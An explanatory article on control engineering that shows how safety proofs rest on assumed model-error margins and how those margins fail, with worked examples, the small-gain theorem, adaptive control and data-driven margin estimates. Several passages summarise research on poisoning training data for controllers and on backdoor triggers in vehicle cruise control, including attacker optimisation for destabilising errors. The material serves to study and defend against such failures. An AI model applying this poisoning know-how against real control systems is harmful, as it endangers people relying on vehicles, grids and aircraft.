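# Why control systems built on assumed error margins can fail when poisoned data or a changed environment pushes their models outside those margins

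## How a controller comes to depend on an error margin

A control system measures what a machine or process is doing and adjusts it toward what its operators want. Thermostats, cruise control, aircraft autopilots and power grid controls all work this way. Engineers design these systems using a mathematical model of the machine or process, and over the past decade or so they have increasingly fitted parts of the design to recorded data. No such model is exact. To show that a system is safe, engineers therefore usually assume a limit on the model's error and prove that the system behaves acceptably for every error up to that limit.

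This argument can fail even if the proof is correct. Someone may tamper with the data engineers use to build the model, or the environment may change after they build it. If the true error then exceeds the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies to the actual car or aircraft.

### The feedback loop

Lane keeping, a driver-assistance function in many cars, is a convenient example. A camera films the road, and software estimates from the image how far the car is from the centre of its lane. A second program turns that number into a steering command. The car moves, the camera films the road again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *BADControl*, describe a common version of the second program, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule:

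$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

Here $u_k$ is the steering command at step $k$, $e_k$ is the car's offset from the lane centre and $T_s$ is the time between steps. The command depends on the present offset, the offset accumulated so far and how fast the offset is changing. The gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set their respective weights.

Engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*, here the car. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements into commands, and the two acting on each other form a *closed loop*. A closed loop is stable if disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. In a stable loop, a car pushed sideways by a gust soon returns to the centre. If the gains are too high for the way the car actually responds, each correction overshoots further than the last and the car weaves more and more widely, even though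 neither the car nor the software is faulty on its own.

The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) lists the potential for instability among the main drawbacks of feedback. It also describes two plants that respond almost identically to a test input, yet when the same controller is connected to each in a feedback loop, one is stable and the other is unstable. A model error that looks negligible in the laboratory can therefore make the system unstable in operation.

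### Where learning enters

A *learned component* is any part of a control system that engineers fit to data. In lane keeping, it may be the model of the plant, the perception software or the tuning of the controller.

How sharply a car turns at a given steering angle depends on its speed, mass and tyres. Engineers can calculate this from mechanics or fit a model to recordings of test drives. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that learn a model of a system's dynamics from data, as well as methods that learn the control rule directly without such a model, for example by trial and error or by imitating an expert.

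An engineer may know very well how a car moves and still have no equation for finding its position in the lane from a camera image, so a neural network usually estimates the position. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) treats the network as a "virtual sensor" and learns the map from images to position together with a bound on that map's errors. But according to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), designers commonly assume that the position estimate is at least correct in the long run, an assumption that is harder to defend for a network whose output depends on the environment in complicated ways. Dean, Taylor and colleagues, in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), instead build measurement error into the safety condition and use that condition to calculate how much error a perception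 system may make.

Tuning is the least obvious of these entry points, because a PID controller has only three gains and does not look like machine learning. But as Burbano and colleagues point out, designers often obtain the gains by running an optimisation over recorded inputs and outputs, so anyone who can change the records can change the gains. Some newer methods compute the controller directly from the records, without first fitting an explicit model. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that this removes a natural checkpoint, because an engineer who fits a model first can inspect it for implausible features before designing the controller.

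### From an unknown error to an assumed bound

*Model error* is the difference between a learned component's output and the truth about the plant or its surroundings. Some of it comes from quantities that vary, such as a car's mass, which depends on its passengers and baggage. Some comes from physics the modeller left out. Åström and Murray's model of a cruise-controlled car omits the details of combustion and the slight delays in the engine's electronics because modelling them would take considerable effort.

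Such omissions are often harmless, but not always. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese design a controller for a motor that moves a beam with a weight on it. They first model the beam as rigid, and in that model the controller responds quickly and suppresses disturbances well. But a real beam bends, and when they add the bending to the model, the same controller makes the loop unstable.

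Robust control, the branch of the subject that deals with this problem, does not require the engineer to find out what the error is. Schuster (2023), in *Uncertainty in SISO Systems*, teaches it as a procedure. The engineer describes a set of plants that might be the real one, checks that the closed loop is stable for every plant in the set, and then checks that it also performs well enough for every one of them. A common way to describe the set is

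$$|P(j\omega) - P_0(j\omega)| \le \ell(\omega) \quad \text{for every frequency } \omega,$$

where $P_0$ is the response of the model to a signal of frequency $\omega$ and $P$ is the response of the real plant. The engineer never knows the left-hand side. Only the bound $\ell$ enters the design.

The *error margin* is the largest model error that the design assumes and provably tolerates. It must be small enough for the controller to handle, which designers can check by calculation, and large enough to cover the real error, which they cannot determine from the model alone because it depends on the plant and its surroundings. Designers can estimate the margin from data, but according to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), such estimates are often heuristic and come out below the true error.

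A very generous error margin can keep a system stable but make it slower. Dahleh and his co-authors design a second controller for a set of plants that includes the flexible beam. The loop is now stable for the whole set, but the beam responds much more slowly than it did on paper with the first controller. A designer who wants a fast and precise system therefore has a reason to keep the margin tight.

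### A conditional guarantee

The result of all this is a theorem with an "if" in it. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the plant, $e(t)$ the model error at time $t$, $\varepsilon$ the error margin and $S$ a set of safe states; for lane keeping, $S$ might contain the positions and headings from which the controller can keep the car in its lane. Then a typical guarantee reads:

$$\text{if } x(0) \in S \text{ and } |e(t)| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } t \ge 0, \text{ then } x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

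An *excursion* is a period in which the model error is larger than the error margin. During an excursion the theorem's condition is false, so the theorem gives no grounds for expecting the car either to stay in its lane or to leave it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model.

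Suppose the proof for a lane-keeping system tolerates an error of up to 20 centimetres in the estimated position. On a wet road at dusk, the network mistakes a seam in the tarmac for the lane line, and the error grows to 60 centimetres. The steering program works as designed, but it guides the car to the centre of a wrongly estimated lane. Any safety check that uses the same estimate will find the car well centred. Excursions beyond the margin are hard to deal with because the system's calculations rely on the model and so don't show that it is wrong.

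Real guarantees tend to depend on several conditions. *SAFTER* (2026) presents a safety filter, a program that alters a four-legged robot's unsafe commands before the robot carries them out, and its appendix is unusually explicit about what the safety theorem covers. The theorem applies to a simplified model of the robot's motion and the obstacles that appear in the current laser scan. It does not cover hidden geometry, moving obstacles absent from the model, arbitrary noise in the scan, or the error with which the robot's whole body follows its commands. The experiments also assume that a separate walking controller follows the filter's commands well enough for the simplified model to apply. Any of the excluded factors, or a failure of this assumption, could take the robot outside the conditions the guarantee depends on.

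### Tampered data and changed surroundings

*Data poisoning* is the deliberate alteration, before deployment, of data that engineers use to fit, tune or calibrate a component. Burbano and colleagues describe two plausible routes into a carmaker's data: an attacker can compromise the data loggers in a test fleet or corrupt an outside supplier's files. Afterwards, the attacker needs no access to the vehicle. In the attack that Digge and colleagues study, all the harm comes through the controller, and nobody interferes with the plant, its sensors or its actuators during operation. The designer may design the controller flawlessly for the plant described in the altered records, but that description does not match the real plant.

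An attacker can choose poisoned data to cause the most harmful model errors. Åström and Murray observe that the standard stability condition is cautious, since only errors in one particular direction bring the loop towards instability and larger errors in other directions can be harmless. A change in the weather has no tendency to produce errors in that direction, but an attacker can search for it. Russo and Proutiere (2021) write this search as an optimisation problem in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, which is to their knowledge the first analysis of such attacks. Among all changes to the data below a certain size, the attacker looks for the one that does most damage once the designer has computed the best controller for the altered data. An attacker can also alter the calibration data, which can make the estimated margin too small without changing the model.

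Security researchers in control engineering have traditionally studied a different threat, *false data injection*, in which the attacker feeds false readings into a system while it runs. A defender with a sound model can look for such an attack by comparing the sensor readings with the model's predictions. Poisoning corrupts the model itself, so the defender cannot rely on those predictions. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) assume that the attacker can rewrite some of the stored measurements but that every measurement during operation is genuine. They leave the combination of both attacks to future work.

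The US standards institute, NIST (2025), similarly distinguishes between poisoning a machine-learning model during training and "evasion", in which the attacker manipulates the inputs of a deployed model. A *backdoor* attack involves both stages. Poisoning plants a weakness in a component, and the weakness stays hidden until a chosen signal, the *trigger*, appears during deployment. In the cruise-control attack of Burbano and colleagues, the trigger is another car that speeds up and slows down in a fixed rhythm. The readings are accurate because the other car really does move that way.

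Environmental change happens during operation and is not deliberate. Rain, snow, worn tyres, a heavy load or a new road layout can make an accurate model inaccurate. Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the conditions in which engineers gathered the data and those in which the system operates. According to *L1-DRAC* (2025), the common assumption that these conditions are the same seldom holds in practice, often because engineers trained the controller in a simulator.

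The controller can also cause a shift. Engineers usually collect data while an older controller or a human driver is in charge. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) analyzes how, when a neural network takes over, the plant begins to visit different states from those in the data, even though the outside world is the same. The shift remains bounded as long as an underlying controller keeps the loop stable, but it may still be larger than the margin.

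*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) shows the practical effect on power grids. Grid operators check whether the network would survive the loss of any single element, and a fast learned model can indicate which checks they may safely skip. A learned controller can push the grid into a more heavily stressed state than the calibration data contain, and the same score from the fast model then corresponds to a higher risk. On two of three test grids, the violation rate among skipped checks exceeded the permitted 15 percent.

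Changes in the environment that nobody intends can still be severe. Snow, for example, can affect every car in a region on the same morning. But engineers can collect data on past winters and expect the next one to be broadly similar, whereas an attacker may choose a method because it is absent from the records.

### Proofs, experiments and field records

A proof about these failures covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody would think to test, and it can also establish that a defence is impossible. It cannot show how often the assumptions hold. Shinohara and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the plant and the data. They acknowledge that such an attacker is unrealistic, and use the assumption to find out what a defender can guarantee in the worst case.

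Experiments show that a failure occurs in a particular simulator or vehicle, and how severe it is. The failure rate in an experiment depends heavily on which attacks or weather conditions the researchers chose, so it is a poor guide to the rate on public roads. A defence that withstands every attack tested may still fail against others.

Field records come from real machines in real conditions, but they are sparse where the safety standard is high. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is about one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Individual cases can still be informative. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet.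 An automatic system, installed less than two years earlier, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The case is good evidence that an automatic rescue can work outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence about learned components, because the controller that failed was the pilot.

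## What control theory proves inside the margin and what happens beyond it

A conditional guarantee is easy to check by hand when the plant has a single state. Let $x(k)$ be the deviation of some quantity from its desired value at step $k$, for instance the tilt of a balanced pole, and let the plant obey

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + u(k) + w(k), \qquad |w(k)| \le 0.1,$$

where $u$ is the command and $w$ a disturbance such as a draught. An engineer has fitted a model in which $a = 1.2$, so a deviation that nobody corrects grows by 20 percent a step, and has chosen the controller $u(k) = -0.9\,x(k)$. The true value is $a = 1.2 + e$, where $e$ is the model error. Putting the controller into the plant gives

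$$x(k+1) = (0.3 + e)\,x(k) + w(k).$$

Each step multiplies the old deviation by the loop factor $\lambda = 0.3 + e$ and adds a fresh disturbance. After $k$ steps the deviation is therefore at most

$$|x(k)| \le |\lambda|^k\,|x(0)| + 0.1\left(1 + |\lambda| + \dots + |\lambda|^{k-1}\right).$$

If $|\lambda|$ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets approaches $1/(1-|\lambda|)$, so the state settles within $0.1/(1-|\lambda|)$ of zero.

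Suppose the engineer assumes an error margin of 0.5. The loop factor then lies between $-0.2$ and $0.8$, and in the worst case the state settles within $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$. A state that starts within 0.5 also stays there, because $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5$. That is a complete safety proof, and it holds for every error up to the margin. Larger errors have quite different effects:

| Model error $e$ | Loop factor | Largest deviation after settling |
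|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 (the margin) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.69 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | no limit; grows 10 percent a step |

The loop stays stable as $e$ passes 0.5, but the guaranteed bound of 0.5 no longer holds. It is too small by a factor of two when $e$ is 0.6, and by a factor of twenty at 0.69. At 0.7 the loop no longer damps deviations, so a steady push of 0.1 accumulates indefinitely. At 0.8 a deviation doubles about every seven steps even without further disturbances, which leaves a monitor little time to raise an alarm.

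These are worst cases, in which the disturbance always pushes the same way. If it were a coin flip between $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, the typical deviation would be about 0.17 at $e = 0.5$ and about 0.7 at $e = 0.69$. An engineer reading the second system's logs would see moderate fluctuations and might not guess that a small further change would make the system unstable.

The first row of the table shows an error of $-0.8$, which is well outside the margin but in a harmless direction. The state settles within 0.2, a tighter bound than at the edge of the margin. The plant is less unstable than the engineer thought, so the controller overcorrects by half each time. The loop is stable for every constant error between $-1.3$ and $0.7$. With $u = -gx$, the loop is stable exactly when $a$ lies within 1 of $g$, so a different gain would move this interval but could not widen it. Choosing $g = 1.2$ would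 have centred the interval on the model and tolerated errors of up to 1 in either direction, but it would have required larger commands.

### The small-gain theorem

Real plants have many states, and their errors are seldom a single wrong number. The standard tool for such cases is the small-gain theorem, which a lecture in NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a workshop course, states and proves. The engineer splits the loop into a known part $M$, which contains the model and the controller, and an unknown part $\Delta$, which contains the error. Each part feeds the other. The gain of a part is the factor by which it amplifies a sinusoidal signal, and its peak gain, written $\|M\|_\infty$, is the largest such factor over all frequencies. If $M$ is stable, the loop is stable for every stable $\Delta$ with

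$$\|\Delta\|_\infty < \frac{1}{\|M\|_\infty}.$$

This is because the product of the two gains is then below 1 at every frequency, so a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

In the example, $M$ receives the signal $e\,x(k)$ and returns the state. It amplifies a constant signal by $1/(1-0.3) = 1.43$ and a signal that alternates in sign at every step by $1/1.3 = 0.77$. The peak amplification is 1.43, so the theorem guarantees stability for any error smaller than $1/1.43 = 0.7$.

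This agrees with the table for positive errors. It is far stricter than the table for negative ones because the theorem also covers errors that are not constant numbers. Suppose the modeller neglected an effect equal to $-0.8$ times the state four steps earlier. The loop then obeys $x(k+1) = 0.3\,x(k) - 0.8\,x(k-4) + w(k)$, which is unstable, and the state swings back and forth with slowly growing amplitude. The same error of $-0.8$ would be harmless if it acted without the delay. An engineer who knows only the size of the error cannot rule out a delay, and 0.7 is the largest size that is safe in every case the theorem covers.

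The theorem's converse is that if the permitted size is larger than $1/\|M\|_\infty$, some stable error within that size makes the loop unstable. The proof constructs this error by finding the frequency at which $M$ amplifies most and choosing an error whose response there is the reciprocal of $M$'s, so that a signal at that frequency keeps going around the loop without weakening. A NASA example compares two controllers for one plant, whose model is uncertain by 10 percent at low frequencies and by more at high ones. The slower controller tolerates errors 3.3 times as large as those assumed. The faster one tolerates errors only 70 percent as large as those assumed, although its phase margin, an older measure of how much delay a loop can stand, is a comfortable 76 degrees. The constructed error makes the faster loop oscillate at 199 radians per second, more than six times the loop's bandwidth.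 Engineers can put that error into a detailed simulation to see its effect there.

With several commands and measurements, the limit can be small. For a simplified model of a spinning satellite in the same lecture, the peak gain is 10.05, and an error just under a tenth of the command's size can destabilize the system if it lets the command for one axis leak into the other in the right proportion. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* extends the converse to certain nonlinear plants whose errors are nonlinear and vary over time, proving that a modified form of the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

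The converse establishes that a harmful error exists just past the limit, but not how likely that error is. If $e$ in the example were drawn uniformly at random between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, it would fall in the unstable range about one time in sixteen. An attacker who could set $e$ anywhere in the same interval would choose 0.8 every time. The proof of the converse nearly gives instructions for finding such an error in a larger system.

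### Planning with tightened limits

Many controlled systems must also stay within hard limits, such as a maximum pressure or the edge of a lane. In model predictive control, a computer plans a sequence of commands that keeps the system within these limits over the next several steps, applies the first command, measures the result and plans again. If the plan ran right along a limit, even a small disturbance could push the system past it. Tube-based predictive control therefore keeps the plan away from the limit by a distance calculated from the assumed disturbance. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the common robust methods.

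In the example, let $z(k)$ be the planned state and $v(k)$ the planned command, with $z(k+1) = 1.2\,z(k) + v(k)$. The controller sends $u = v - 0.9\,(x - z)$ to correct departures from the plan. If the model is exact, the departure $d = x - z$ obeys $d(k+1) = 0.3\,d(k) + w(k)$, and if it starts at zero, its size never exceeds $0.1/0.7 \approx 0.14$. The tube is the band within this distance of the plan. If the state must stay within 2, the planner uses a limit of about 1.86, which keeps the actual state within 2 for any disturbance of size up to 0.1.

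If the disturbance reaches 0.2 instead of 0.1, the departure can grow to 0.29 and the state to 2.14. The violation is modest and proportional to the excess, because a larger disturbance alone does not make a linear loop unstable. The effect on the planner may be worse. Designers usually prove that if a valid plan exists now, one will exist at the next step (recursive feasibility), but that proof also relies on the assumed bound on the disturbance. A larger disturbance can take the plant to a state from which no plan meets the tightened limits. The software then has no command to send unless its programmers provided a fallback. If the actuator is too weak for the distance, no command would bring the state back.

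Model error is harder to accommodate than disturbance. It adds the term $e\,x(k)$ to the departure, and the simplest approach is to treat this term as more disturbance. With $|e| \le 0.5$ and $|x| \le 2$, the total disturbance is at most 1.1, so the tube widens to 1.57 and the planner can use only the range up to 0.43. A bound of 0.65 on $e$ would leave no room. Tubes whose width varies with the state leave the planner more room. The calculation is also circular, because the tube is meant to keep the state within 2, but the bound of 1.1 holds only while the state is within 2. Once the state leaves that range, the extra term is larger than the designer assumed and can push the state further out.

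### Optimal controllers without a margin

The engineer calculates each of these margins for one particular design. In the 1970s there was some hope that optimal design would supply a good margin automatically. A linear-quadratic regulator minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. If it measures every state exactly, the loop stays stable as long as the actuator is more than half as strong as in the model, with no upper limit.

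Engineers can rarely measure every state of the system they want to control. They usually turn to the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which estimates the missing states with a Kalman filter, a program that runs a copy of the model and corrects it with each new measurement. Doyle's (1978) *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* showed that adding this filter leaves no guaranteed stability margin.

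The paper consists of one counterexample, an unstable plant with two states. Let $m$ be the ratio of the actuator's real strength to its strength in the model. The filter runs on the assumption that $m = 1$. The loop can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{d f}, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \quad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma},$$

where $q$ is the weight that the designer puts on deviations and $\sigma$ is the assumed strength of the disturbance. With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $d$ and $f$ equal 10, and an actuator 1 percent stronger than the model makes the loop unstable. Larger values shrink the margin towards zero. Since $d$ and $f$ always exceed 4, no choice of the two numbers makes the loop tolerate an actuator that is 6.25 percent too strong. Doyle adds that engineers had often treated exactly these changes, cheaper control and a stronger assumed disturbance, as informal ways of making a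 design less sensitive.

LQG controllers can still be robust. For this same plant, a designer can recover nearly all of the regulator's margin by assuming a very strong disturbance that enters only where the command does. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. Likewise, a controller can be optimal for a learned model and still tolerate almost no error in that model.

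Even as a model approaches the true system, the controller designed for it may not approach optimal performance. *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) studies this problem for plants with random disturbances. If the models converge to the true one in total variation, a strict measure that compares the probabilities of all possible events, the controllers' performance approaches the optimum under mild conditions. Models fitted to data typically converge only in a weaker sense, in which the averages of continuous quantities converge. A model that predicts a next state of exactly 1.001 when the truth is exactly 1 is very close in the weaker sense but as far away as possible in total variation, because each assigns zero probability to the other's next state. For the weaker sense, Kara and Yüksel need further restrictions on the plant and its sensors,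 and they give counterexamples where the controllers do not become nearly optimal.

### A controller that adapts itself into instability

An adaptive controller corrects its model while running instead of relying on a fixed one. An early one was aboard the X-15 rocket plane that broke up in flight in 1967. By 1980 theorists had proved several adaptive schemes stable for linear plants with unknown parameters. The proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which describes roughly how directly its output responds to a sudden command. Nobody knows this exactly for a real machine, because every machine has some fast vibration or lag that the model leaves out.

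In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined what happens without this assumption. Their simulated plant was a first-order system with an additional fast, heavily damped response that the controller's design left out. The controller adjusted two gains to make the plant imitate a reference model. They set it to hold a constant output and added a small sinusoidal disturbance to the measurement. For a long time the output seemed to have settled, with a slight ripple, but one of the gains was drifting steadily, and eventually the loop became unstable. When they chose a frequency at which the plant's lag turns corrective feedback into reinforcement, the loop became unstable through a growing oscillation instead. A constant disturbance also eventually made the loop unstable, although it had to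 be much larger to do so in a comparable time.

The drift comes from the adaptation rule, which changes each gain at a rate proportional to the product of a measured signal and the tracking error. A persistent disturbance at frequency $\omega$ appears in both. The product then contains a term like

$$\sin^2 \omega t = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\omega t,$$

whose average is not zero, so its integral, and with it the gain, grows without limit. A weaker disturbance only delays the outcome. Rohrs and colleagues find that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving it buys four times as long. In terms of margins, the neglected fast response was within what the loop could tolerate at the start, and it did not change. The controller raised its own gain until the tolerance had shrunk below it.

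Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. On a milder reading, the trouble came from the constant reference signal, which contains only enough information to determine one number. The controller was adjusting two gains, so they could drift along a line of combinations that fitted the data equally well. Designers can add a varying test signal that is strong enough and slow enough, or freeze the adaptation when the data are uninformative. Either remedy helps in the simulated case, but each adds an assumption about the signals the system will receive. The MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes usable stability margins for adaptive control as a long-standing open problem and proposes a solution for linear plants whose states the controller can measure.

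### Changing the model only when the data contradict it

Ho and colleagues avoid the continuous adjustment that caused the drift. Their method starts from a large set of candidate models. A selector tracks which candidates could have produced all the data so far, given the assumed limit on disturbances, and picks one. It switches only when new data rule that candidate out. A conventional robust design procedure then supplies a controller for the chosen model, with a small margin $\rho$ around it.

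Count as a mistake every step at which the plant violates its requirements. If the selector moves economically, the total number of mistakes over unlimited time is at most

$$M_\rho\left(\frac{2\gamma D}{\rho} + 1\right),$$

where $D$ is the width of the candidate set, $\gamma$ measures how much the selector moves beyond what the data force on it, and $M_\rho$ is the worst number of mistakes when the chosen model is always within $\rho$ of the truth. The argument is a kind of travel budget. The surviving candidates only ever become fewer, so the selector can cover only a limited distance, and each stretch of length comparable to $\rho$ costs at most $M_\rho$ mistakes. In 900 simulated settings of a standard task, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, the method did only slightly worse than a controller that knew the true model.

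Even when the number of mistakes is finite, one of them can be very bad. The same paper also bounds how far the state can stray. For the economical selector, this bound contains the factor $e^{\alpha\gamma D}$, where $\alpha$ describes how strongly a wrong model affects a single step. Doubling the width of the candidate set squares this factor.

For the one-state plant of the example, the exact bound is now known and is much better. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) assumes that $a$ is constant but unknown, that it lies within $\Delta$ of a known value, and that disturbances are at most 1. It proves that the best possible controller keeps the state within $1 + \Delta$, however large $\Delta$ is. A fixed gain works only when $\Delta$ is less than 1. The optimal controller uses the midpoint of the values of $a$ that are still consistent with the data.

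For disturbances of up to 0.1, the result means that a controller with a model error anywhere between $-2$ and $2$ can keep the state within 0.3, if it starts at zero. In the worst case, the first disturbance moves the state to 0.1, which gives no information about $a$, so the controller uses the midpoint, $a = 1.2$. If the true error is 2, it adds $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ and the next disturbance adds 0.1, so the state reaches 0.3. Only an error of 2 could have produced a jump that large, so the controller can now calculate $a$ exactly and bring the state back to within 0.1 at the next step, which limits the damage to a single spike. The controller never uses deliberate test signals, which Ho proves would only raise the peak.

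There is only one spike because $a$ is constant. If $a$ may change at every step and $\Delta$ is 1 or more, no controller can guarantee any bound, since the worst sequence of changes always makes the plant push in the same direction as the command. Old data then don't help predict the next step. Parameters that change slowly fall between these extremes. *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* (Bartos, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) combines a simple running estimate of the parameters with a linear-quadratic regulator and proves the combination stable, provided the set of possible parameters is small enough and the estimate moves in small enough steps. The paper's bound on the accumulated squared deviation includes a term that grows with the total change in the parameters, so a plant that never stops changing can keep accumulating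 error, although its state remains bounded.

More states make the problem harder. By the small-gain theorem, the more a loop amplifies disturbances, the less model error it is guaranteed to tolerate. Adaptive controllers for unknown systems unavoidably amplify disturbances by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states, so the theorem certifies almost no tolerance for a large system. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) points out this limit and constructs a controller that does better. With $d$ states, it tolerates unmodelled effects of up to $1/(12\sqrt{d})$ of the state's size, about 4 percent for four states, regardless of how uncertain the linear part of the model is. The controller needs as many independent commands as there are states. It also learns by sending large test commands, which Ho's result rules out for one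 state when the peak is what counts. Its amplification of disturbances still grows exponentially, so even a stable loop could pass through states that would destroy a real machine.

### What lies outside the proofs

The adaptive results considerably loosen the condition on the model but do not remove it. Ho and colleagues assume that the true plant is among the candidates. If it is not, the mistake bound no longer applies, and the data may eventually rule out every candidate or leave a wrong one. The one-state controller likewise needs a correct limit on the disturbance. If a disturbance exceeds that limit, the controller may permanently discard the true value of $a$, after which it will treat a wrong value as correct.

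The loop's good behaviour is also weak evidence that the real error is small, because the error is harder to detect when the controller holds the plant steady. In the example, measuring one step determines $e$ only to within $0.1/|x|$, because the disturbance is unknown. With no model error the state stays within 0.14, and at that distance a single step leaves an uncertainty of 0.7, as large as the error that would make the loop unstable. More steps help if the disturbances are random and average out, but may not help if somebody chooses them.

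Some errors beyond the margin are harmless, as $-0.8$ is in the example, but identifying them all for a plant with many states requires more information about the plant than the model contains. Engineers therefore treat every error beyond the margin as potentially serious, and how they arrived at the number 0.5 matters a great deal.

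## How margins are estimated from data and what the estimates assume

In the balanced-pole example, the engineer assumed that the model error would stay within 0.5. In practice, such a margin usually comes from recorded data and an assumption that the data alone cannot confirm. Set-membership methods assume a limit on the noise, Gaussian-process methods assume a limit on how irregular the unknown function is, and conformal prediction assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

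### Limits on noise and slope

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate $a$ in the plant $x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + u(k) + w(k)$ and believes that the disturbance $w$ always stays between -0.1 and 0.1. With the command $u$ set to zero, a one-step test that takes $x$ from 1 to 1.4 puts $a$ between 1.3 and 1.5. A second test, from 1 to 1.58, puts it between 1.48 and 1.68. The true value must lie in both ranges, so $a$ is between 1.48 and 1.5, and a model with $a = 1.2$ is wrong by at most 0.3. This method, called set-membership estimation, rules out values in the same way as the adaptive method of Ho and colleagues and uses the largest remaining error as the margin.

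Now suppose that the true value is 1.5 and that a gust of $-0.2$ hits the second test, which ends at 1.3. The engineer, still assuming a limit of 0.1, concludes that $a$ lies between 1.2 and 1.4. Combined with the first test, this leaves 1.3 to 1.4 and a margin of 0.2, although the true error is 0.3. Nothing in the calculation looks unusual. A larger violation of the noise limit would have been easier to notice. A gust of $-0.35$, for example, would have produced a range that does not overlap the first one, which would have shown that the limit was wrong.

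For nonlinear plants, engineers often add a limit on slope. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, apply this idea to a program that tunes a controller by trying out settings on the real machine, and that must never try one whose performance is below a safety threshold. If a tested setting $x'$ gave the reading $y$, the noise is at most $E$, and performance changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$ between settings, then the performance at any other setting $x$ satisfies

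$$f(x) \ge y - E - L\,d(x, x').$$

Suppose a setting scores 8, the noise is at most 0.5, the slope is at most 2, and the threshold is 6. The program may try any setting within 0.75 units, since $8 - 0.5 - 2 \times 0.75 = 6$. If the true slope can reach 4, performance at that distance could be as low as 4.5. Engineers can use the same reasoning to bound a model's error between the points where they have measured it.

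An engineer can derive a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation. Measured data are a weaker basis because the function may be steeper between the tested points than the slope calculated from any two of them. Fiedler and colleagues add that estimating the slope on the real machine requires trying settings that must already be safe. A slope limit can also fail when the surroundings change. For example, tyre grip drops within a metre on a patch of ice, even if it varied gently on the test track.

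### Gaussian-process bounds

A slope limit allows the function to turn sharply anywhere, so the bound widens quickly away from the data. Gaussian-process regression assumes more smoothness and usually gives tighter bounds. It predicts the function at a new point from measurements at similar points, using a formula called the kernel to define similarity. The result is a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the data and larger far from them. The margin has the form

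$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x), \qquad \beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance the engineer enters into the regression, the matrix $K$ contains the similarities among the measured points, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails anywhere. The difficult quantity is $B$, an upper limit on the *norm* of $f$. The norm is a single number that measures how much the function varies, with rapid variation weighted most heavily.

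The value of $B$ matters a great deal because, once the kernel is fixed, $\sigma(x)$ depends only on where the measurements are taken, not on their values. A surprising or altered reading therefore changes the prediction but not $\sigma(x)$.

In practice, programmers often skip the formula. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for safe tuning, used a rule of thumb, such as setting $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4. They tested $\beta = 2$ on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drawing 10,000 data sets from each. On average, the function left the band at one or more points for 27 percent of the data sets, though the rate varied widely between functions. With a norm of 10, the formula gives a $\beta$ above 10, so the band was less than a fifth as wide as the proven one.

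They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function. With $\beta = 2$, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the formula and the true norm, it never did. With the formula and a guessed norm of 2.5, which was too low, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the chosen $\delta$ of 1 percent should have limited them to about 100.

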